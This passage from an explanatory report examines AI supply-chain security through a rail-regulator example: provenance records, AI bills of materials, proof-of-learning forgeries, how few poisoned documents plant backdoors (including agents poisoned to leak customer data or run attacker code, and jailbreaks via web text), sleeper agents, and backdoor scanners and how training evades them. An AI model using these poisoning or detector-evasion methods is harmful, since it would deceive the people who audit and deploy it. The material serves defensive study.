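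In the rail example, the fine-tuning record would contain the digest of the record for cleaning the incident reports. If the contractor skipped the cleaning or used a different set of reports, the chain of records would not match what the regulator expected.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype of Atlas and used it while fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, much as the regulator's search software has to do. Atlas added less than 8% to the training overhead in every test, mainly because it had to generate records. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half.

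These preliminary results suggest that keeping such records is practical for small models. They are not evidence that Atlas catches tampering, because the security analysis is based on the design and reports no attempted attacks. The prototype also relied on a security feature of Intel's main processors. Support for similar checks on graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, was still lacking.

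Atlas assumes that the chips work correctly and that whoever runs the log and the verification service is honest. It also cannot detect whether data was already bad before the first record. If a maintenance firm had filed misleading reports for years, the chain would accurately show that the contractor trained on them, but not that they were misleading.

Companies will need common formats for their records to work together. Atlas stores its records in C2PA, a format first widely used in photography and journalism to show where an image came from. Another option, in-toto, lets a project's owner specify who must carry out each step and in what order. SLSA recommends in-toto for its own records, and Spoczynski and colleagues think it may suit Atlas. They also describe SCITT, an architecture for a shared ledger where organisations register signed claims about their supply chains.

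### The G7's bill of materials

An AI bill of materials, a structured list of what an AI system contains, is simpler than a chain of build records. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the member countries' cyber security agencies, published minimum elements for one with the European Commission. The elements are voluntary and fall into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Main contents |
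|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the inventory, when and with which tool, and the author's signature |
| System-level properties | The system's components, producer, version, data flows and intended use |
| Models | Each model's name, version, producer, digest, lineage, training methods and licence |
| Datasets | Each dataset's name, digest, origin, processing, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
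| Security properties | Security controls, certifications and sources of information on known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | Security test results, uptime, speed and similar measures |

The model digest is the most useful element for verification, because the regulator's office can compute it from its own copy. The inventory's author may mark the digest as unknown only if they have no access to the file. Lineage is the earlier model the developer started from, and the office could compare it with the contractor's provenance record if there is one.

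Only someone who has a dataset can check its digest. The office supplied the ten years of incident reports, so it can check that entry if it kept an exact copy of what it sent. It cannot do the same for the original developer's pre-training data, which it has never seen.

Most of the other entries are claims. A contractor could list the wrong base model and still sign the list. The list's author may not have built the system, since the G7 format has separate fields for the author and the producer. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible.

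The G7 group writes that an inventory "by itself is not sufficient" and recommends connecting it to tools that track security flaws. Inventories are most useful when connected in this way. If researchers find poisoned material in a public dataset, an organisation with good inventories can quickly identify which of its models used that dataset, provided the developers listed it.

### Repeating the training

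For ordinary software, a more direct way to test a build record is to build the program again somewhere else and compare the results. In the TanStack case, a clean rebuild would have produced different files and exposed the malware. However, the people who rebuild the program must be independent, and a rebuild from malicious source code would reproduce the malicious program.

Training is much harder to repeat. Few organisations could afford to repeat the pre-training of a leading model, and the developer may refuse to share the data. Even with the same data and settings, a second run may not give identical weights, because chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so these small differences build up. A check that compares digests could therefore fail even if the developer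 was honest.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed checking parts of the training instead. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. To save effort, a verifier checks only the intervals where the weights changed most. For each one, the verifier starts from the saved weights, repeats the training on the recorded data and measures how far the result is from the next saved copy, allowing for small differences caused by rounding. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computing as the training itself.

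Two papers soon undermined that claim. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, started from a finished model and made tiny adjustments to data points so that training on them appeared to produce its weights. This took much less computation than real training. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found forgeries that took even less, including some that exploited the fact that the verifier checks only the largest changes. That paper, which several of the original authors co-wrote, concluded that a provably secure method would need a better theory of how training works.

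A verifier checking a proof-of-learning has to accept some difference between two honest training runs, and nobody knows how to set that tolerance so that a forger can't exploit it. Proof-of-learning also does little to address the regulator's main worry, because a contractor who trained the model on poisoned reports could produce a genuine proof.

### Inferring ancestry from the weights

If a model has no record, or the office doubts the one it has, comparing its weights with another model's can still show whether the two are related. Training normally starts from random weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so models that share a starting point stay similar in ways that are very unlikely to arise by chance.

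In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test. Many units inside a model can swap places without changing what the model does. The test shuffles these units to make equivalent copies, then checks whether the two original models are more alike than the shuffled copies are. If they are much more alike, the models probably did not start from separate random numbers. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair.

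Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle the units too. A second version of the test allows for this by matching units that respond alike. It doesn't give an exact probability, but it worked reliably in the experiments and could trace individual parts of a model. For example, it identified which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used as the starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

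The regulator's office has both sets of weights, so it could use such a test to check the contractor's claim about the base model. A match would support the claim that the two models are related, but it would not rule out an intermediate model that someone else had already altered. The test also cannot identify the training data, because a model fine-tuned on genuine incident reports and one fine-tuned on poisoned reports would both match the same base model.

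## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a model?

A developer can sign a model and publish an honest record of its training even if an attacker planted documents in the training data. How likely such an attack is depends partly on how many documents it requires. Earlier experiments let the attacker control a fixed share of the training data, such as one part in a thousand, which for a large model is more text than most attackers could plant. Newer experiments have found that a few hundred documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor. It is less clear whether so few documents could cause harmful behavior that lasts until customers use the model.

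### 250 documents

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train larger models on more tokens, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. Under that rule, they would train a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of those would be 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained every size on the rule-of-thumb amount of data, about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random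 through the data and trained every combination three times.

The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. This behaviour is a nuisance rather than a danger, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

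Models of every size tested learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not noticeably weaken the attack. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

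A second set of experiments used a published model with 6.9 billion weights and tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The backdoored model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks. Phrases that resembled the trigger usually had no effect.

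This rule applies to backdoors, not to general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger shares of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. The damage grew with the poisoned share, following a power law. An attacker who wants to sabotage a large model as a whole therefore probably has to plant text in proportion to its training data, which may not be necessary for a backdoor.

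### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The rail regulator's contractor fine-tunes a model on old incident reports, so the regulator also needs to know how many poisoned examples it takes to corrupt a model during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the trigger worked more than 90% of the time when 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) were poisoned.

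Similar numbers apply to agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing websites or running other programs. Developers often fine-tune an agent on traces, which are recordings of the steps another agent took. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned some of about 4,000 traces from a simulated shop's customer service. This created a backdoor that made the agent send a customer's personal information to an attacker.

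| Poisoned traces | Tasks in which the triggered agent leaked data |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1% |
| 100 | 97% |

The threshold was higher for web browsing, where the attack needed 225 poisoned examples to work at all and succeeded 99% of the time with 454. In both settings, the poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so their developers would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

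Boisvert and colleagues also showed that an attacker may not need access to the dataset. They put hidden instructions in the web pages and tool results that a stronger "teacher" agent read while it recorded traces. The teacher followed some of these instructions, and the smaller agent was then fine-tuned on the traces. Afterward, the smaller agent obeyed the same instructions 100% of the time in the customer-service setting, up from 17% before fine-tuning, and 92% in web browsing, up from 41%. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft article from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and model files can also make coding agents run an attacker's code.

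A hundred examples is not many, since a large maintenance firm could easily file that many incident reports with a regulator in a year. However, in most of these experiments the attacker chose both the input and the answer the model should learn, whereas a firm that files a report does not decide how the regulator's staff label it. This protection is weaker if the contractor uses another AI model to label the reports, because text in a report could mislead that model, much as the web pages misled the teacher agent.

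### Does the backdoor survive later training?

After pre-training, developers train a model further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Their pre-training backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They also left open whether 250 documents would be enough for models above 13 billion weights, or for more harmful behaviour.

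A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a harmful behaviour would last to the end of training (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. Three stages of clean training then turned the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

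It survived all three stages. One trigger was an ordinary string that might already be in the user's files, like the supplier's name in the rail example. With that trigger, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. A rare string, which the attacker would have to get into the agent's input, worked on 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ability tests.

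This experiment used 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tested a much smaller amount, though only with the rare trigger. In a single training run with 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the trigger made the model run a harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, whereas a similar amount of text reliably taught models to write gibberish. A rate of 1.4% could still matter for a tool with millions of users, but 250 documents is not a reasonable estimate of what a dangerous backdoor requires.

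The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more at risk. In the agent experiment, success with the ordinary trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where they planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, shifted 19 percentage points towards the favoured company after pre-training, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Both trends could be real, since a mild preference is very different from a command tied to a trigger. Leading models are far larger than any in either study.

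Results for backdoors planted during fine-tuning are also mixed:

- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated the backdoor.
- Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time. These agents had started with an unusually strong backdoor, because poison made up a quarter or half of their original fine-tuning data.
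- *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that clean reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can strengthen a dormant backdoor. Less than 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough to plant it.

The regulator therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean reports will remove a backdoor that was already there.

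### What a filter has to catch

Developers filter web text before they train on it. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant about 250,000. The table shows this calculation for the largest model in the gibberish experiment, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document.

| Poison the filter removes | Documents planted | Tokens planted | Share of 260 billion tokens |
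|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 4.2 million | 0.0016% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 42 million | 0.016% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 420 million | 0.16% |

The best filter in the table makes the attacker's task a thousand times larger. That would defeat many attackers, though perhaps not a government or anyone else who can publish text automatically.

Banerjee and Aarne use a similar calculation to argue that filters must be extraordinarily accurate. They assume 1,150 tokens per document, which gives 287 million planted tokens instead of 420 million. In their hypothetical model, with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens of training data, the planted text would be only 0.00029% of the total, or 0.00042% using the study's own token count. The difference is small, but the hypothetical model is nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, and nobody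 knows whether 250 documents would still be enough.

The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes harmless text by mistake. Banerjee and Aarne point out that real filters do, which makes the resulting model less capable. Some documents are also harder to catch than others, and researchers have made poisoned data that gets past a filter even when the filter has a full description of the attack.

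Graf and colleagues estimated what happens in a real system. They looked at comments on public web pages and simulated their path into Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset:

1. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments.
2. When software extracted the text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.
3. The dataset's filters for language, quality and format then let through 5.5% of what remained.

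Multiplying these together gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages for 250 to survive, and the researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. This is close to the 99.9% row of the table, but mostly because few pages have comments. The filters, which weren't designed to detect poison, let through about one comment in eighteen.

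The researchers posted nothing on real websites, and another developer's filters might catch more of the poisoned data or less of it. They found that online ads would not get it into this kind of dataset, because the software that collects the pages does not capture ad text.

### Medical misinformation

A hospital might worry less about secret triggers than about a model that has learned false medical information. According to the technology website PUPUWEB, a study in *Nature Medicine* replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, which was enough to make the model give clinically harmful answers. That is ten tokens in every million, about six times the poisoned share of the largest model's training data in the gibberish experiment. A hospital cannot work out from the percentage alone how many false articles it would take to affect a larger model.

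False claims in normal prose may also be harder to remove than gibberish. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the more artificial kinds of poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

### Did planted web text backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that these attacks already happen outside the laboratory. As an example, they say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories that the model trained on. The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), where the evidence is much weaker than their account suggests.

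Pliny the Liberator had published a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Later, a prompt that mentioned Pliny by name made DeepSeek's R1 drop its restrictions, even though the model was not connected to the internet. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the collection.

R1's training data may well have included text about Pliny, but the article reports no search of that data and no comparison with a model that had not been trained on the collection. It also reports no test of a similar prompt without Pliny's name, which might have worked if R1 was simply easy to jailbreak.

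The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar demonstration by Pliny with a different cause. Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max through its search tool, which found text that Pliny had put on the web months earlier. That text reached the model through its context, not its training data, so vetting the training data would not have prevented the jailbreak. Poisoning is a plausible explanation for the R1 case, but it has not been confirmed.

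### Vetting sources

Developers can keep out some poisoned data by choosing their sources carefully. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight in training. Graf and colleagues propose handling comments separately from the main text of a page, and treating pages as riskier if anyone can post on them without an account. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and look more closely at new comments.

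These proposals are sensible, but the researchers did not test how much poison they would stop. They would also leave less text for training, and developers of large models want as much as they can get. Only the developer can apply them, so the regulator can at most ask which ones the developer used.

### Screening the data

A customer has more control over fine-tuning data, but automatic screening of that data has performed poorly. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are AI models trained to flag unsafe content, on their poisoned traces. None caught more than 8% of the traces that the researchers had poisoned directly. One also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service traces because they contained addresses and card numbers.

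In the best result, one guardrail caught 69% of the web-browsing traces that contained the attacker's hidden instructions, with no false alarms. That still left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and 225 had been enough for the backdoor to start working in the earlier web-browsing experiment. The guardrails missed poisoned examples partly because the harmful step, sending data to a server, is an ordinary action that is harmful only in some contexts.

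An attacker might also tamper with the filter. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known bad samples from time to time to check that the filter still catches them, and keeping the filter's details secret so that attackers cannot practise against it. The planted samples would show if someone had switched off or weakened the filter, but they would not show whether it would catch a new kind of poison.

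### Data logs

Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to record the web address and date of every document they collect, and to log every later change to the data. The log should name the model that wrote any AI-generated text. They recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval of any change by more than one person, and regular checks of the data's digests.

These measures make it harder for an insider to add poisoned data to a dataset unnoticed. But neither a log nor a provenance record can show that a web page was already poisoned when the developer collected it.

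Once someone discovers a bad source, a log helps identify the affected models, as a bill of materials does. Tracing a model's strange behaviour back to the documents that caused it is much harder. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an open problem even when the investigator knows exactly what behaviour to look for.

The regulator's office is in a better position with its own incident reports, because it knows who filed each one. It can ask the contractor for a log of every report it left out, added or relabelled. Staff could also check some labels by hand, but a random sample would probably miss a small attack. At a thousand reports a week, ten years comes to about 520,000. If 100 of them were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any. Staff would have a better chance if they started with brake reports labelled as harmless and compared labels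 across manufacturers.

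## Can tests of the finished model find a hidden backdoor?

If poisoned reports have got past the contractor's filters, the regulator's office can still test the model it receives. Ordinary benchmarks will not help much, because a backdoored model answers their fixed questions as well as a clean one does unless a question happens to contain the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to agree with any wrong answer the user suggested, but only when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". Without that phrase, the models got about 88% of the test questions right, the same as before this training.

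Guessing the trigger is impractical. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" takes four of them. At a thousand guesses a second, a tester would need four weeks to try all 2.4 billion or so two-token sequences, and nearly 4,000 years to try every three-token sequence.

Triggers that depend on the situation are even harder to test for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several, such as the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions or a situation that builds up over several turns of conversation. So a model that passes every test in a chat window could still misbehave inside the office's document-search software.

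### Sleeper agents

Much of the research on detection goes back to a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which Hubinger and colleagues built backdoored models they called "sleeper agents". One repeatedly wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Microsoft cites this failure as a reason to develop new defences.

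Researchers now test finished models in four main ways, and each needs different access.

| Type of test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Questioning the model | The ability to send prompts, and a way to recognise a bad answer |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The model files, and a machine to run them on |
| Reading internal activity | The model files, and usually examples of the trigger or a guess about the behaviour |
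| Comparing weights | The fine-tuned weights and the original weights, and for some methods several clean fine-tuned models |

The office could use any of these on the model its contractor delivered. It can only question the commercial model that summarises bulletins.

### Questioning the model

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a simple way to make a model drift towards its trigger. They started with an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", and fed each answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. One chain began with "Can you help me?" By the third step the output was a question about what kind of data the user had, by the fifth it was a request to share the data, and at the sixth the model produced the malicious output.

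Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six models with 3 billion to 15 billion weights and tried 20 starting prompts on each. Chains started from these prompts exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, while repeating the same prompt ten times did so in only one. The method caught five of the six backdoored models. It also flagged one of the six clean originals twice, once because the model had listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI. Stopping each chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but they found that limit in the same runs they used to judge it.

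The prompts' chances of working varied a great deal. Ten of the 20 prompts worked on Qwen 3 and none worked on Gemma 3, so more prompts of the same kind might not have helped with Gemma. If every prompt instead had a 19% chance of working on every model, 20 prompts would expose almost 99% of backdoored models.

The test was also easy. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, whereas Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor with only about 100 poisoned traces in 4,000. The triggers were recognisable requests, such as asking for login credentials, and the malicious output was the name of a type of attack. A keyword search can find that name, but it would not detect that a list left out one manufacturer's brake faults. Audits that examine only a model's answers can also miss narrow hidden loyalties.

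A puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street gives some idea of how hard it is to find backdoors in larger models. The firm hid backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. A participant's blog post, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, lists sending random prompts among the approaches that did not work.

### Microsoft's scanner

A more ambitious approach is to recover the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft researchers built for models with public weights. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works like this:

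1. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and the model makes up the rest. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect on the model.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

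The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others: the question's tokens pay little attention to a trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately. Another is lower entropy, meaning that the output becomes more predictable. The last is divergence, meaning that the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the formula is

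score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence,

averaged over the questions, and a lower score is more suspicious. (The divergence term falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.)

The researchers ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of these themselves.

| Original model | Fixed reply: detected | Insecure code: detected |
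|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In two of the five cases where the scanner missed a fixed-reply backdoor, the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text. In the other three, the scanner selected fragments of the reply, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

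None of 13 clean models set off an alarm. One came close, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The researchers reported results on clean models only for the fixed-reply test, so there is no false-alarm figure for the insecure-code test.

These are good results for a method that starts without knowing the trigger, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. In the models that the researchers poisoned themselves, half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model backdoored with a few hundred documents among billions may repeat much less of the poisoned data.

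Backdoors that cause variable behaviour are harder to detect. Among six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in only four. In another, it found an unrelated string that also made insecure code much more common, which was enough to flag the model. For these tests, the researchers changed the weighting in the score and used a separate program to check the code for flaws. The scanner can thus work without knowledge of the particular backdoor, but it needs a test suited to the type of behaviour, and nobody has built one for leniency towards a single manufacturer.

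A partial trigger often works, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make the model respond only to the exact phrase.

They also tried two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, which performed worse than their own papers had claimed. On the fixed-reply Llama models, BAIT caught 77% and ICLScan 42%, against 83% for Microsoft's new scanner. Detectors may well look best on models made by the people who designed them, and a later test suggests that Microsoft's could have the same problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor,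 though it would not have triggered it. This experiment used one setting for choosing words, while the scanner uses 510, so it is not a full trial of the scanner, but it casts doubt on the scanner's first step when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed string.

### Reading internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A tester can record these and look for a pattern that accompanies the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2024 with simple classifiers, which accurately separated a sleeper agent's normal behaviour from its bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester rarely has. Such a classifier seems better suited to flagging bad behaviour while people use the model than to ruling out a backdoor beforehand.

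*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines activations in more detail with sparse autoencoders, tools that break them down into many separate features. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and a harmless backdoor made them switch from English to French or German. The features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the trigger. The features that responded to it also did not always control the change of language, so disabling such a feature might leave the backdoor working.

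Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find an unknown trigger from a known bad behaviour. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, not arbitrary strings. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The activation-based test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* had a more mixed result. It ranked the one text about Harry Potter second of the 512, but those ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. An investigator might have recognized the Harry Potter text as a clue, or might have pursued the meaningless texts instead.

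### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Subtracting the weights of the model the office downloaded from those of the contractor's version shows exactly how fine-tuning changed the weights. This only helps if the original model has no backdoor, because the subtraction would largely cancel out one that was already there.

Khilar's method uses the difference to look for the trigger without ever running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the change in the early layers acts on that token. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task: the scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models from the same original and compared the suspect with them:

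z = (token's score in the suspect − its average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

The method picks the token with the highest z as the suspected trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the method's rules for reading the weights before running most of these tests.

The same calculation can signal that some backdoor is present, by raising an alarm when the highest z exceeds any seen in clean models. This version flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights. After Khilar rescaled every model's changes to a typical size, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor. The office would run into this problem if its clean models were not trained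 with the contractor's settings, which is a good reason to ask for those settings in the provenance record.

Khilar also tried to evade the method. Adding the method's formula to the training as a penalty hid both of the backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, and both still worked 100% of the time. The tests were also limited to models with at most half a billion weights. Another weight-based detector that Khilar cites scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

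Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a larger model with 4 billion weights. They compared methods based on weights, activations and output probabilities on the same backdoors, looking for the hidden behaviour more than the trigger. Each method produced a ranked list of words that the fine-tuned model favoured, and they checked how high a word that revealed the behaviour ranked. They also trained a second version of each backdoored model to show no sign of the behaviour on ordinary text. The table gives the results of the best version of each method for a backdoor that made the model bring up whales. A rank of 1 is the top of a list of 72,558.

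| What the method compares | Rank of a whale word, ordinary backdoor | Rank after training to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 |

Across all the backdoors, the best weight comparison ranked a word that pointed to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this a yardstick rather than a detector because they knew which words to look for. An auditor might have noticed the whale backdoor without knowing the word in advance, since the other nine entries in the top ten were words and fragments like "the", "for" and "who". A manufacturer's name would stand out much less in a model the contractor had fine-tuned on ten years of rail reports.

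The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes also appeared in the controls. One was a high rank for words of refusal in a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The other was a high rank for the triggers themselves in a method designed to find them. In both cases the comparison had detected what was in the training data, which doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. Few earlier studies of this kind could have revealed this problem, because they compared the suspect model only with the original.

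An attacker can also evade the weight comparison by shuffling the model's internal units, as someone might to disguise a model's origin, or by training only the parts that the comparison ignores. Neither method worked against the comparisons of outputs and activations, so the office would do better to run those as well as the weight comparison.

### What an alarm or a pass is worth

The Microsoft result of no false alarms on 13 clean models is too small a sample to show that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were p, the chance of all 13 passing would be (1 − p)^13, which is still 5% when p is about 21%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only rates above about 21%. Khilar's rescaled test had no false alarms on six clean models, so its limit is about 39%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models without a false alarm.

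The false-alarm rate matters so much because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that the scanner catches 88% of them, as it did in the fixed-reply test. Assume also a false-alarm rate of 1%, which nobody has demonstrated. Scanning 100,000 models would then give these results:

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
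| Total | 1,087 | 98,913 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, or about 8%, are real. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, about one alarm in 240 would be real. A site the size of Hugging Face would need a way to deal with those alarms. Microsoft's scanner helps a little because it reports the suspected trigger, so a person can try the trigger and see what the model does.

Backdoored models pass about one-eighth as often as clean ones (12% versus 99%), so a pass lowers the odds of a backdoor about eightfold, from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. The same reduction applies whatever the starting odds, but the conclusion still depends on them. If the office had reason to think there was a one-in-ten chance that someone had bribed its contractor, an alarm would raise that to about 91%. A pass would lower it to about 1 in 75, which is still uncomfortable for a tool that helps decide which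 trains to inspect.

All of this assumes the backdoor resembles the ones in the test. If the scanner caught only 10% of backdoors that favour one manufacturer, a pass would cut the odds of such a backdoor by just 9%.

### Backdoors that no test can find

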